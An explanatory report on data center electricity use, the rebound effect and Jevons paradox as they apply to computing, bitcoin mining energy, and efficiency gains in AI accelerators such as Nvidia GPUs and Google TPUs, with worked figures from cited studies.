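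Growth in data centers' electricity use slowed after 2005. Koomey (2011), in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*, estimated that worldwide use rose by about 56 percent in those five years, the midpoint of a range from 33 to 78 percent. The range is wide because the power used by each server and PUE were uncertain. Growth slowed mainly because companies installed fewer servers than IDC had expected. Some companies had begun to use servers more fully, but the financial crisis of 2008 also reduced purchases, so the slowdown was not entirely due to efficiency.

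Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimated that electricity use by US data centers grew nearly 90 percent from 2000 to 2005, 24 percent from 2005 to 2010, and only 4 percent from 2010 to 2014, when it reached 70 TWh. Annual server shipments also grew more slowly, by 3 percent a year after 2010 compared with 15 percent in the early 2000s.

### Counting the world's data centers for 2010 to 2018

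The most influential global estimate is by Eric Masanet, Arman Shehabi and colleagues, including Koomey, in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020). They built a bottom-up model, which starts from the equipment. In outline:

electricity = (servers + storage + network devices) × PUE

Each term in the brackets is the number of devices multiplied by the electricity that one device uses in a year. Different kinds of data centers have separate calculations, because a company's server closet and a cloud provider's warehouse differ greatly in their cooling and in how busy their machines are.

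Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Data center growth in the United States*, used the same approach for the US and give its details. They calculate a server's power from its idle power, its maximum power and its utilization, the average share of its capacity in use:

power = idle power + utilization × (maximum power − idle power)

A typical two-processor server in 2010 drew 216 watts when idle and 365 at most. At 10 percent utilization, the assumed average for a company's own data center, it drew 231 watts. At 40 percent, the figure used for the largest cloud data centers, it drew 276 watts, so it did four times the work on 19 percent more power.

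Koomey (2020) summarizes the worldwide results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, and the next table shows some of them. A compute instance is a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer and can share a physical server with other virtual machines.

| Quantity | Change from 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances | 6.5-fold (up 550 percent) |
| Data traffic | 11-fold |
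| Storage capacity | 26-fold |
| Physical servers | up 30 percent |
| PUE | down 25 percent |
| Electricity | from 194 to 205 TWh, up 6 percent |

The number of compute instances per unit of electricity therefore rose about sixfold (6.5 / 1.06 ≈ 6.1), or about 25 percent a year, which is a doubling every three years. The number of instances grew slightly faster, at about 26 percent a year. Electricity use rose by slightly less than 1 percent a year, consistent with the break-even rule.

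The amount of computation per instance varies. One instance may run a small website and another a demanding database, and a typical instance in 2018 could probably do more than one in 2010. If so, both computation and computations per joule grew more than these figures indicate. The comparison between them would not change, because a larger instance raises both by the same factor.

### Where the sixfold gain came from

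*How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) names better equipment, virtualization and the move to large cloud data centers as the main causes. Virtualization software lets several virtual machines share one server. Before it became common, companies often gave each application its own server, which did very little for most of the day. Cloud providers keep servers even busier by combining the work of many customers, whose busy hours differ.

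Two of the factors follow directly from the published results. PUE fell by 25 percent, which contributes a factor of 1.33 (1 / 0.75). The number of physical servers per instance fell fivefold (6.5 / 1.3), partly because of virtualization and partly because servers with faster processors and more memory can host more instances at the same utilization.

Shehabi and colleagues estimated that average server utilization in the US was 14 percent in 2010 and projected 28 percent for 2020, which implies roughly a 1.75-fold rise by 2018. If the rest of the world was similar, more powerful servers account for the remaining factor of about 2.9. But the electricity used per server, including its share of storage and networks, rose about 9 percent (1.06 / (1.3 × 0.75) ≈ 1.09), so the net gain from hardware was about 2.6-fold.

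| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 2.6 | 53% |
| Fuller use of servers | 1.75 | 31% |
| Lower PUE | 1.33 | 16% |
| Together | 6.1 | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. The division is approximate, since it depends on US projections and leaves any growth in the size of an instance out of the hardware gain. If the efficiency of servers in use doubled every 2.9 years, as it did for new models at full load, it would have risen almost sevenfold in eight years, and a typical instance would have had about 2.6 times as much computing capacity in 2018 as in 2010.

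Koomey's summary also reports that "server energy intensity" fell by a factor of four. This overlaps with the fivefold fall in servers per instance, since faster processors reduce both the energy per computation and the number of servers needed. Multiplying the two figures together with the gain from PUE would therefore give a 27-fold improvement, more than four times the actual one.

If hardware alone had improved, the same number of instances in 2018 would have required about 480 TWh instead of 205. In the earlier US study, Shehabi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They calculated how much electricity data centers would have needed if processors had kept improving but utilization, idle power, PUE and the power of disks and network ports had stayed at their 2010 levels. Under those conditions, US data centers would have used more than 600 TWh extra over the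 decade to 2020, nearly doubling their total use.

### Savings available only once

PUE cannot fall below 1.0. A data center that improves from 2.0 to 1.1 saves 45 percent of its electricity, but removing all the remaining overhead would save only 9 percent of what it still uses. *Data center energy and AI in 2025* (Mytton, 2025) reports that the average PUE fell from 2.5 in 2007 to 1.58 in 2023 but had been flat for several years by then. Google's data centers already have PUEs between 1.08 and 1.19.

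Utilization has a limit too, because it cannot exceed 100 percent and operators keep spare capacity for busy hours and breakdowns. Shehabi and colleagues expected utilization in the largest data centers to reach 50 percent by 2020 and considered 70 percent possible with the best available practices. Doubling utilization from 14 to 28 percent halves the number of servers needed for a given amount of work, but operators cannot repeat that doubling more than once or twice.

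Cloud migration combines these savings. Suppose a company moves its work from a server closet with 10 percent utilization and a PUE of 2.0 to a large cloud data center with 40 percent utilization and a PUE of 1.25. Even if both use the two-processor server described earlier, the same work takes less than a fifth of the electricity. A company can make this move only once, and most have done so. According to Mytton, cloud and shared facilities held 74 percent of US servers in 2023, compared with less than 10 percent in 2010. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton (2026) adds that the major AI companies started out in such facilities, so they have nothing to gain from moving.

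Savings from lower idle power also run out. After that, only better hardware and software can raise efficiency further, and hardware has improved more slowly since voltage stopped falling.

Masanet and colleagues thought the known savings could offset one more doubling of computing demand after 2018, but they did not claim that electricity use would stay flat. At the growth rate of the previous eight years, demand would double in about three years. Masanet and Lei warned that AI in particular might then outpace efficiency. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) found in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that electricity use by US data centers reached 192 TWh in 2024.

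### Disagreement over the totals

*How much energy do data centers use?* reports an estimate by Ralph Hintemann of the Borderstep Institute in Berlin that data centers used 400 TWh in 2020, about twice the 196 TWh based on Masanet's work. For 2021, Hintemann and his Borderstep colleague Simon Hinterholzer gave a range of 350 to 500 TWh. Mytton, who reviewed 258 estimates from 46 publications with a colleague, considers the global models from Masanet's group and the Borderstep group the only credible ones.

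The difference in years explains only part of the gap with the 2018 figure. If use had grown 12 percent a year after 2018, it would have risen from 205 TWh to 288 TWh by 2021. The rest must come from different inputs, possibly because operators rarely publish their numbers of servers, utilization or power use. Poor data on Asia may also contribute. Masanet and Lei call for better data on the region, particularly China, where capacity was growing quickly. Koomey reported in 2011 that 10 to 30 percent of the servers in many data centers were "comatose", using electricity but doing no useful work, and that sales-based counts probably missed some of them.

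A constant undercount would make the 205 TWh figure too low without changing the growth rate, but an undercount that rose over time would hide growth. In an extreme case, the figure for 2010 would be correct but data centers would have used 350 TWh in 2018, the bottom of Hintemann and Hinterholzer's range for 2021. Electricity use would then have grown 80 percent in eight years rather than leveling off. Efficiency would still have risen 3.6-fold and offset most of the 6.5-fold growth in computing.

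Revisions to the bottom-up estimates are larger than the growth those estimates show. Koomey's midpoint for 2010, published in 2011, implies about 238 TWh, while Masanet and colleagues used 194 TWh for the same year. Their figure gives a 6 percent rise to 205 TWh in 2018, but Koomey's would give a 14 percent fall. For the US, the laboratory's 2016 estimate of electricity use in 2014 was 70 TWh, which it had lowered to about 60 TWh by 2024. The evidence supports slow growth, but the figure of 6 percent is too precise.

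The plateau may also have ended before 2018, which a comparison of only 2010 and 2018 would not show. In the newer US series that Mytton quotes, electricity use stayed around 60 TWh from 2014 to 2016, then grew about 13 percent a year to 76 TWh in 2018. The 2016 report had projected almost no growth for the rest of the decade.

Analysts make top-down estimates by scaling up an older total with an indicator of demand, such as Internet traffic or investment in data centers. Scaling the 194 TWh of 2010 by the 11-fold growth in traffic would give more than 2,100 TWh for 2018, about a tenth of the world's electricity. Analysts usually allow for some gain in efficiency, but often too little. Mytton cites a 2015 article that predicted 1,200 TWh for 2020, at least two and a half times any of the estimates above for that year.

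Data traffic is also a poor indicator of electricity use. A network device draws nearly the same power however much data it carries, so its consumption depends mainly on the number and speed of its ports. According to UC Santa Barbara, Koomey and Masanet list confusing traffic with energy use among the common errors in this field.

Masanet and Lei examined the claim that data centers emit as much carbon dioxide as aviation, about 900 billion kilograms a year. If data centers use 205 TWh of electricity a year, each kilowatt-hour would have to produce 4.4 kilograms to reach that total, more than four times as much as a coal-fired power plant emits per kilowatt-hour. The claim would be false even if data centers used 400 TWh.

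### Networks, personal devices and manufacturing

The 205 TWh figure for data centers excludes phones, PCs, home routers and the networks that connect them to data centers, as well as cryptocurrency mining. Electricity use elsewhere could therefore have grown while the data center total stayed flat, especially as people moved storage and computing between their own machines and the cloud.

Network equipment inside buildings used 51 TWh worldwide in 2008, according to *Data Network Equipment Energy Use and Savings Potential in Buildings*. Of the 18 TWh used in the US, office switches accounted for about 40 percent and household equipment for 30 percent. Mytton's figure of 260 to 360 TWh for all data networks in 2022 also includes telecommunications companies' equipment.

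Phones reduced the electricity that people need for simple tasks. Charging a phone with a 15-watt-hour battery every day takes roughly 7 kilowatt-hours a year, allowing for losses. Kawamoto and colleagues estimated that a home desktop and monitor used 106 kilowatt-hours in 1999, and an office desktop and monitor used 418. A phone saves electricity only when it replaces time on a PC, and it depends more than a PC does on networks and data centers.

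For devices that use so little electricity, manufacturing becomes a large part of the total. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites a 2021 review that attributed 2.1 to 3.9 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to all digital technology. About 30 percent of that came from extracting materials, manufacturing and transport. The share of energy may differ from the share of emissions because factories and users often get their electricity from different sources.

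Huber and Mills estimated that manufacturing a PC took 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, about as much as they thought a PC used in a year. If their manufacturing figure was right, the Berkeley measurements imply that making a PC took as much electricity as using it for more than nine years at home or more than two in an office. A new home PC that used half as much electricity as the old one would then take about 19 years to save as much electricity as it took to make. Data center servers run day and night. At the 2005 average of 257 watts, a server used about 2,250 kilowatt-hours a year, excluding cooling, so a more efficient replacement could save the electricity used to make it much sooner.

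## The rebound effect and how cheaper computation can raise energy use

In the 1860s, when British industry ran on coal, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would exhaust the country's supply sooner, although many people expected them to make it last longer. Economists have since applied his argument to cars, refrigerators and computers.

### Jevons and coal

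Jevons (1865), in *The Coal Question*, called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that economical use of fuel would reduce its consumption. He treated an industry's coal use as the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns, an identity much like the one for computing. When a blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron then falls, buyers want more of it, and the additional furnaces eventually burn more coal than the improvement saved. Jevons thought that even where this did not happen within a single industry, that industry's progress would stimulate others that also burned coal.

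Jevons offered the steam engine as evidence. In less than a century, the work an engine did per bushel of coal had risen ten- to fifteenfold, which means efficiency doubled every 25 to 30 years. Thomas Savery's early engine had wasted so much heat that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". The steam engine became worth using widely only after later engineers reduced its fuel consumption.

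Jevons's most striking figures came from the Scottish iron industry. The coal it used per ton of iron had fallen by more than two-thirds, yet its total coal consumption had risen tenfold, so output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Demand for iron was also growing for other reasons, so these figures do not prove that efficiency caused the increase in coal use. Efficiency raised the industry's coal use only if output would have grown less than tenfold without it. Jevons quotes an 1851 book that attributed the growth of the iron trade only "in some part" to fuel-saving furnaces.

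Jevons also made an exception for households, which burned about a third of Britain's coal. He accepted that if families used less, most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground for later generations.

British coal production did not peak until 1913, according to Fix's *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (2024). In 1936, John Maynard Keynes nevertheless called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated" (*William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*, 2014). Ecological economists later named the idea the Jevons paradox.

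### Khazzoom, Brookes and Saunders

The question came up again after the US Congress called for efficiency standards for household appliances in 1978. In *Economic Implications of Mandated Efficiency in Standards for Household Appliances*, Khazzoom (1980) objected that forecasts of the savings assumed that each 1 percent rise in efficiency would cut energy demand by 1 percent. He argued that people would use a more efficient appliance more often and buy more appliances and related equipment. He concluded that indiscriminate standards would backfire, but that selective standards combined with higher prices could work.

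Besen and Johnson (1981), in *Economic implications of mandated efficiency standards for household appliances*, replied that a mandatory standard must raise the combined cost of buying and running an appliance. People would then use it less, and each use would take less energy, so total energy use would have to fall. This reasoning assumes that buyers already choose the appliance with the lowest combined cost, but they may not, for instance when a landlord buys the refrigerator and a tenant pays for the electricity.

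The reply is weak for computers, whose efficiency rose mostly without regulation while their prices fell. The furnace owners Jevons described often had to weigh a large initial investment against lower fuel bills. For decades, a computer buyer who waited two years could get the same performance from a cheaper, more efficient machine.

Khazzoom wrote about individual appliances, while the British economist Len Brookes made a similar argument about whole economies. According to *The Energy Rebound Battle* in Issues in Science and Technology, Harry Saunders named the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate after them in 1992. The postulate is that if energy prices stay constant, every cost-effective efficiency improvement raises an economy's energy use above what it would otherwise have been.

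Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and neoclassical growth*, examined the claim with standard models of economic growth, in which businesses produce goods from capital, labor and energy. He found that backfire is possible in these models, depending mainly on how easily businesses can substitute energy for capital and labor. If they can do so easily, cheaper energy services lead them to use much more energy. Saunders also found that using capital or labor more efficiently can raise energy use, which matters for computing because its hardware has become so much cheaper. He states in the abstract that he does not regard his analysis as proof of the postulate.

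Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, point out that such results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The same kind of model produces no rebound if businesses must combine energy, capital and labor in fixed proportions.

### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

As a formula, the rebound effect is:

rebound = 1 − actual saving / expected saving

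The expected saving is what engineers would calculate by assuming that people's behavior stays the same. Gillingham and colleagues give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10, but its owner runs it more and saves only 9, so the rebound is 10 percent of the expected saving. At 100 percent the saving disappears, and above 100 percent the improvement increases energy use, which is called backfire. The expected and actual savings are both relative to the energy people would have used without the improvement, which may be more than they used the year before.

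*The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a UK Energy Research Centre review of more than 500 studies and reports, divides rebound into direct and indirect effects. Suppose a company replaces its servers with more efficient ones. If it then runs more calculations because each costs less, the extra energy they use is direct rebound. If it spends the savings on business flights, the energy used by those flights is indirect rebound. The company's lower electricity use may also slightly reduce the price of energy, so that other people use more, which Sorrell also counts as indirect. Economy-wide rebound is the sum of all these effects.

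Gillingham and colleagues illustrate the effect of lower energy prices with oil. If more efficient cars reduce demand, the price of oil drops and some other drivers buy more. With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1.0, these extra purchases cancel about 30 percent of the saving. With elasticities of 0.6 and 0.2, they cancel about 76 percent. This price effect alone cannot cancel the whole saving, because the price stays down only as long as total demand is lower than before.

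Claims of economy-wide backfire, in which greater efficiency raises total energy use, rely mostly on the idea that efficiency speeds up economic growth. Efficient technology may expand the industries that use it, inspire inventions elsewhere or free money for new activities. Gillingham and colleagues consider this growth the part of the rebound effect with the least concrete evidence.

### How rebound depends on the price of computation

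Direct rebound in computing depends on three quantities: the size of the efficiency gain, energy's share of the cost of computation, and the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the amount of computation rises when its price falls by 1 percent. Let efficiency rise by a factor *g*, let energy make up a share *s* of the cost, and let the elasticity be a constant *ε*. If competition passes the saving on to users and nothing else changes, the new price as a fraction of the old is

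*P* = (1 − *s*) + *s* / *g*

The amount of computation grows by a factor *Q* = *P*^(−*ε*), and energy use changes by a factor of *Q* / *g*. The expected saving, as a fraction of the original energy use, is 1 − 1/*g*, and the actual saving is 1 − *Q*/*g*. Substituting both into the definition of rebound gives

rebound = (*Q* − 1) / (*g* − 1)

Backfire therefore occurs when computation grows by a larger factor than efficiency.

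Suppose efficiency doubles, energy is 10 percent of the cost of computation, and the price elasticity of demand is 1.2. The price of computation falls 5 percent, to 0.90 + 0.10/2 = 0.95 of its earlier level, and the amount of computation grows by a factor of 0.95^(−1.2) = 1.063, or about 6 percent. Energy use therefore falls 47 percent instead of the expected 50, so the rebound is about 6 percent of the expected saving.

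If the other costs also halve, the total price of computation falls by half. With the same elasticity, computation grows by a factor of 2^1.2, or 2.30. Each computation uses half as much energy, so total energy use rises about 15 percent (2.30 / 2 = 1.15). The rebound is 130 percent of the saving expected from efficiency.

If the full price of computation falls as fast as efficiency rises, a *g*-fold efficiency gain changes energy use by a factor of *g*^(*ε* − 1), where *ε* is the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity slightly above or below 1 makes a large difference over time. After a hundredfold improvement, energy use would be 2.5 times its original level with an elasticity of 1.2, and 60 percent below it with an elasticity of 0.8.

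If only efficiency improves, demand must be much more sensitive to price for backfire to occur. When energy is 10 percent of the cost of computation, doubling efficiency raises energy use only if the elasticity exceeds 13.5. When energy is 40 percent of the cost, the elasticity must exceed 3.1.

Electricity is usually a small part of the total cost of an ordinary computer. An office desktop in 1999, excluding its monitor, used about 213 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $17 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the computer cost $1,000 and lasted four years, the hardware cost $250 a year, and electricity made up about 6 percent of the total. Including software, repairs and the user's time would reduce that share.

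### Separating efficiency from cheaper hardware

The two worked cases differ only in hardware prices and other non-energy costs. The table adds the case in which those costs halve but efficiency stays the same.

| What improves | Price of computation | Amount of computation | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency doubles | down 5% | up 6% | down 47% |
| Other costs halve | down 45% | up 105% | up 105% |
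| Both | down 50% | up 130% | up 15% |

Cheaper hardware causes the increase in the last row. If hardware would have become cheaper anyway, energy use is 1.15 times its original level instead of the 2.05 times it would have reached without the efficiency gain, a reduction of 44 percent.

History mostly resembles the last row, since smaller transistors made computation both cheaper and more efficient. Measuring the effect of efficiency alone would require a period in which price and efficiency did not improve together.

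The calculation by cost share can also underestimate the effect of efficiency, because some uses of computers are impossible without it. A phone that used as much power as a 1990s desktop would burn its owner's hand and drain its battery in minutes, even if the electricity were free. Efficiency made the phone practical, as improvements did for Savery's engine, rather than lowering the price of using it by 5 percent. Heat limits also affect the cost of hardware, because a more efficient processor needs a smaller fan and power supply, and more of them can run in a building with a given electricity connection. Some of the saving listed under "other costs" in the table may therefore be a result of efficiency.

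Sorrell makes a similar point about the whole economy. Energy efficiency gains often come with more productive use of capital, labor and materials, and together they increase the rebound.

### Estimates for cars and household appliances

Most measurements of direct rebound come from driving and household energy use. Researchers usually estimate how much demand changes when the price of energy changes, then assume that people respond the same way to greater efficiency. Doubling a car's miles per gallon, for example, cuts the fuel cost per mile as much as halving the price of fuel would. In these studies, elasticity measures how strongly demand responds to the energy cost of using the product, so an elasticity of 0.2 implies a direct rebound of about 20 percent for a small improvement in efficiency.

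Gillingham and colleagues selected studies that dealt carefully with cause and effect, for example by following the same users over time or running experiments. They put less trust in studies that only compare different places at one point in time, because places with expensive fuel also differ in other ways. The table shows some of the studies they selected, with minus signs omitted.

| Energy use | Place and period | Elasticity |
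|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | Illinois, 2003–2004 | 0.1 |
| Household electricity | California, 1999–2007 | 0.09 |
| Driving | Canada, 1990–2004 | 0.08 |
| Driving, new vehicles | California, 2001–2009 | 0.23 |
| Driving | Germany, 1997–2009 | 0.46 |
| Gasoline | US, 1975–1980 | 0.21–0.34 |
| Gasoline | US, 2001–2006 | 0.03–0.08 |

Most of the selected studies imply a direct rebound of 5 to 25 percent. Sorrell's earlier review found a similar rebound of under 30 percent for household heating, cooling and driving in rich countries, and perhaps closer to 10 percent for transport. These estimates cover short or medium periods. Over longer periods people can buy different cars or move house, which probably makes demand respond more but also makes the response much harder to measure.

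Some studies observe people who receive a more efficient product. In a field trial of clothes washers, the economist Lucas Davis found an elasticity of only 0.06. The households washed somewhat more clothes by putting more in each load, and the new machines were larger and gentler. In a Mexican program that subsidized new appliances, Davis and colleagues found that replacing an old refrigerator reduced a household's electricity use by only 7 percent, and replacing an air conditioner increased it. The new appliances may have been larger or quieter, so Gillingham and colleagues warn against treating these results entirely as a response to efficiency.

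Estimates of economy-wide rebound vary more. Gillingham and colleagues do not expect it to exceed 60 percent in most cases. They add 30 percent for consumer responses, 25 percent for lower energy prices (drawing on Severin Borenstein's calculations for oil) and 5 percent for economic growth, and call the result a subjective judgment. Sorrell was less confident that economy-wide rebound is moderate, noting that several models had produced rebounds above 50 percent. He still found no evidence that efficiency routinely raises an economy's energy use.

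Rebound reduces energy savings, but people also benefit from the extra use. Gillingham and colleagues therefore think policies to suppress it would probably do more harm than good unless the pollution is severe. Sorrell recommends energy or carbon taxes that rise as efficiency improves, to keep the cost of using energy services about constant. In the example where energy is 10 percent of the cost of computation, doubling efficiency cuts the price of computation by 5 percent, and doubling the price of electricity would exactly cancel that cut.

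### Evidence for information technology

Computing fits two categories for which Sorrell expects different rebounds. He expects small rebounds from consumer electronics, because electricity is a minor part of their cost and has little influence on how people use them. He expects large rebounds, and possibly backfire, from technologies that spread through the whole economy and change how businesses work. His examples are steam engines and electric motors, but computers fit the description well.

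The size of the rebound effect depends largely on the scope considered. Few people leave a laptop running longer because it uses 20 watts instead of 30, so efficiency probably has little direct effect on use. Over several decades, cheap and compact computers created new industries, but efficiency was only one of the reasons. Elasticity estimates based on household electricity bills provide almost no information about that process.

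Personal computers also resemble the Mexican appliances, because buyers received a new product along with the efficiency gain. Most buyers preferred a faster computer to one that used less power, so a new machine at full load used almost as much electricity as the one it replaced.

Fix uses history to argue for backfire in computing. Modern computers perform about a trillion times as many computations per unit of energy as the first ones, but the world's energy use for computing did not fall by the same factor. Instead, manufacturers put chips in phones, cars and refrigerators. This history shows that demand grew faster than efficiency over the long run, but not that efficiency caused the growth. As Gillingham and colleagues explain for energy use in general, a proper test would compare two worlds that differed only in the efficiency improvement. They also note that the few studies that found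 backfire in historical data did not appear in economics journals, where the standard of proof for causation tends to be higher.

Company totals also can't show on their own whether rebound occurred. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists rebound among the mechanisms that can increase AI's environmental damage. It reports that Google's emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019 despite efficiency improvements. Google's business also grew in those years, so its emissions could have risen without any rebound.

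In *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) modeled the energy that AI saves or adds outside the data center, in US commercial buildings, industry and transport. They use the same break-even condition in a different form. If AI reduces the energy per unit of output by 20 percent, energy use rises only if output grows more than 25 percent. With full adoption, they estimate that commercial buildings would save about 64 TWh a year, while industry would use about 366 TWh more and transport about 328 TWh more. These figures cover all fuels, not just electricity.

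These results depend heavily on the assumed rebound. He and colleagues acknowledge that no AI-specific estimates exist for these sectors, so they adapt figures for other technologies, including a long-run rebound of about 32 percent for road transport. At the midpoints of their ranges for industry, AI reduces energy per unit of output by about 17 percent and raises output by about 58 percent. Output would have to respond very strongly to lower costs to rise that much. The study can help identify where backfire could occur, but it does not measure actual backfire.

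### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is an unusually clear case of the rebound effect because its software prevents more efficient computers from producing more bitcoins overall. The network records transactions in blocks. Computers called miners compete to add each block by repeating a fixed calculation, called a hash, until one of them obtains a number below a target. The winner receives new bitcoins and transaction fees. About every two weeks, the software adjusts the target so that blocks keep appearing every ten minutes on average.

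If every miner doubles its hashing, the software makes the target twice as hard to reach, and the miners together earn the same number of bitcoins as before. Each miner still has a reason to buy more efficient machines, since they reduce its costs and allow it to win a larger share. New machines join the network until mining is no longer profitable enough to attract more. Total electricity use then depends on how much miners earn:

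electricity used = miners' revenue × electricity's share of their costs ÷ price of electricity

The equation assumes that competition keeps costs close to revenue, and it does not include machine efficiency. If efficiency doubles and electricity's share of costs stays the same, miners perform twice as many hashes with the same electricity, so rebound is 100 percent.

The next table gives approximate figures for July of each year. The machine efficiencies are those that Bitmain, the leading manufacturer, lists for its S9, S19 Pro and S21 models. A terahash is a trillion hashes. The minimum electricity is what the network would have used if all its machines had matched the efficiency listed for that year.

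| | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joules per terahash | 98 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| Million terahashes per second | 1.5 | 120 | 600 |
| Minimum electricity, TWh per year | 1.3 | 31 | 92 |
| Miners' revenue per day, without fees | $1.2 million | $8 million | $29 million |

Actual electricity use was higher because many miners had older machines. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated it at about 138 TWh a year in mid-2024. The 2016 minimum is probably the furthest below the true figure, because the S9 had only just gone on sale.

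From 2020 to 2024, the efficiency of new machines rose 1.7-fold and hashing rose fivefold, so the minimum electricity needed tripled. Miners' revenue rose about 3.5-fold, because the price of a bitcoin increased sevenfold while the number of new bitcoins per day halved. Revenue and electricity therefore grew by similar amounts, as the equation predicts. Efficiency gains saved little or no electricity, but they did not cause the increase, which came mainly from the higher price of bitcoin.

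Cryptocurrency mining differs from most computing in that extra hashes have no value to the miners as a group. People who edit video or forecast the weather want the results of the computation, and they can reach a point where more computation is not worth the cost.

### Reasons not to assume backfire

Demand for many services eventually saturates. The gasoline estimates suggest this, since the US elasticity fell from at least 0.21 in the late 1970s to less than 0.08 in the early 2000s. He and colleagues assume only small rebounds in commercial buildings because cheaper heating and cooling does not make people want much more floor space or longer working hours. Sorrell expects larger rebounds in developing countries, where many people still lack the services they want. However, the studies that Gillingham and colleagues collected for poorer countries mostly found elasticities of 0.1 to 0.4,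 similar to those for rich countries.

Demand for personal computing shows signs of saturation too. Personal computers rarely run at full load, even though their owners could do far more computing at little extra electricity cost. A person can read only so many pages or watch so many hours of video in a day, however efficient the device. This limit is weaker for software that runs unattended, including much of the work in data centers and AI, because demand for it can grow without taking more of anyone's time.

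Some growth would also have occurred without better efficiency, because populations and incomes rose, networks spread and programmers invented new applications. Data centers illustrate how much this matters. From 2010 to 2018 their computation grew about 6.5-fold on only about 6 percent more electricity. The rebound depends on how much computation would have grown without the sixfold gain in efficiency:

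| Growth in computation without the efficiency gain | Implied rebound |
|---|---|
| 6.5-fold | 0% |
| 4-fold | 12% |
| 2-fold | 44% |
| 1.06-fold | 100% |

Backfire would mean that, without the efficiency gain, computation in data centers would have grown less than about 6 percent in eight years. That is hard to believe, because smartphones, online video and cloud services spread around the world in that period. Data centers probably had some rebound in the 2010s, but efficiency almost certainly left their electricity use lower than it would otherwise have been.

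## AI chips since 2016 and where their efficiency gains come from

Most AI computing runs on accelerators, chips specialized for one kind of work. The main kinds are graphics processors (GPUs), a market that Nvidia dominates, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an overview by a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year, doubling about every two years. That is faster than the doubling every 2.6 years that Koomey found for computers after 2000, but slower than Koomey's law. Much of the gain came from changes that chipmakers can make only once or a few times, such as adding circuits for matrix arithmetic and switching to less precise numbers.

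### Why AI suits specialized chips

An AI model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called matrices, and training or using it mostly involves multiplying matrices. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*n*³ FLOP, half of them multiplications and half additions. The chip has to read only 2*n*² numbers to do this, so it uses each number *n* times.

This reuse can save a lot of energy. By Horowitz's figures for 45-nanometer chips, reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes roughly 650 to 1,300 picojoules, while multiplying two such numbers takes about 4. If a chip fetched both numbers from main memory for every multiplication, the fetches would use at least 300 times as much energy as the multiplication. With *n* = 1,000 and each number fetched only once, they would use only 1.3 to 2.6 picojoules per multiplication. Real chips cannot keep whole matrices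 beside their arithmetic circuits, so they process the matrices in blocks and fetch each number several times.

Matrix multiplication also follows a fixed pattern, so one instruction can control thousands of operations, which avoids most of the overhead of a general-purpose processor.

### Matrix units

An ordinary GPU core completes one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, each of which multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds a third, completing 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that Tensor Cores and hardware support for 16-bit numbers together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

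Google's TPUs use a systolic array, a grid of small circuits that each multiply two numbers, add the result to a running total and pass numbers to their neighbors. A whole row of the grid can therefore use a number that is read from memory only once. Each 128×128 array in the TPU v2 of 2017 completes 32,768 operations per cycle, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026).

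Jouppi and his colleagues at Google report that the company's first TPU delivered 30 times the performance per watt of GPUs of its time and 80 times that of CPUs. Part of this advantage came from lower precision, since the TPU calculated with 8-bit integers and the GPUs with 32-bit floating-point numbers.

### Nvidia's chips at 16-bit precision

Comparing chips at the same precision separates efficiency gains due to better hardware from those due to less precise arithmetic. The table gives the energy per trillion FLOP at 16 bits, calculated as a chip's rated power divided by its maximum speed. The results for the P100, A100 and B200 come from *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and those for the V100 and H100 are calculated from Nvidia's specifications. For Rubin, the newest generation on sale, the speed comes from Nvidia and the power from *Vera Rubin* (Chu,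 Patel and Nishball, 2026).

| Chip | Rated power | Trillion FLOP per second | Joules per trillion FLOP | Gain over previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 300 W | 21.2 | 14.1 | |
| V100 (2017) | 300 W | 125 | 2.4 | 5.9-fold |
| A100 (2020) | 400 W | 312 | 1.28 | 1.9-fold |
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 989 | 0.71 | 1.8-fold |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 2,250 | 0.44 | 1.6-fold |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800–2,300 W | 4,000 | 0.45–0.58 | none |

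Efficiency rose 32-fold between the P100 and the B200, doubling every 1.6 years, the same pace as Koomey's law. It rose 11-fold from 2016 to 2020 but only 2.9-fold from 2020 to 2024, when it doubled every 2.6 years, the rate Koomey found for computers after 2000.

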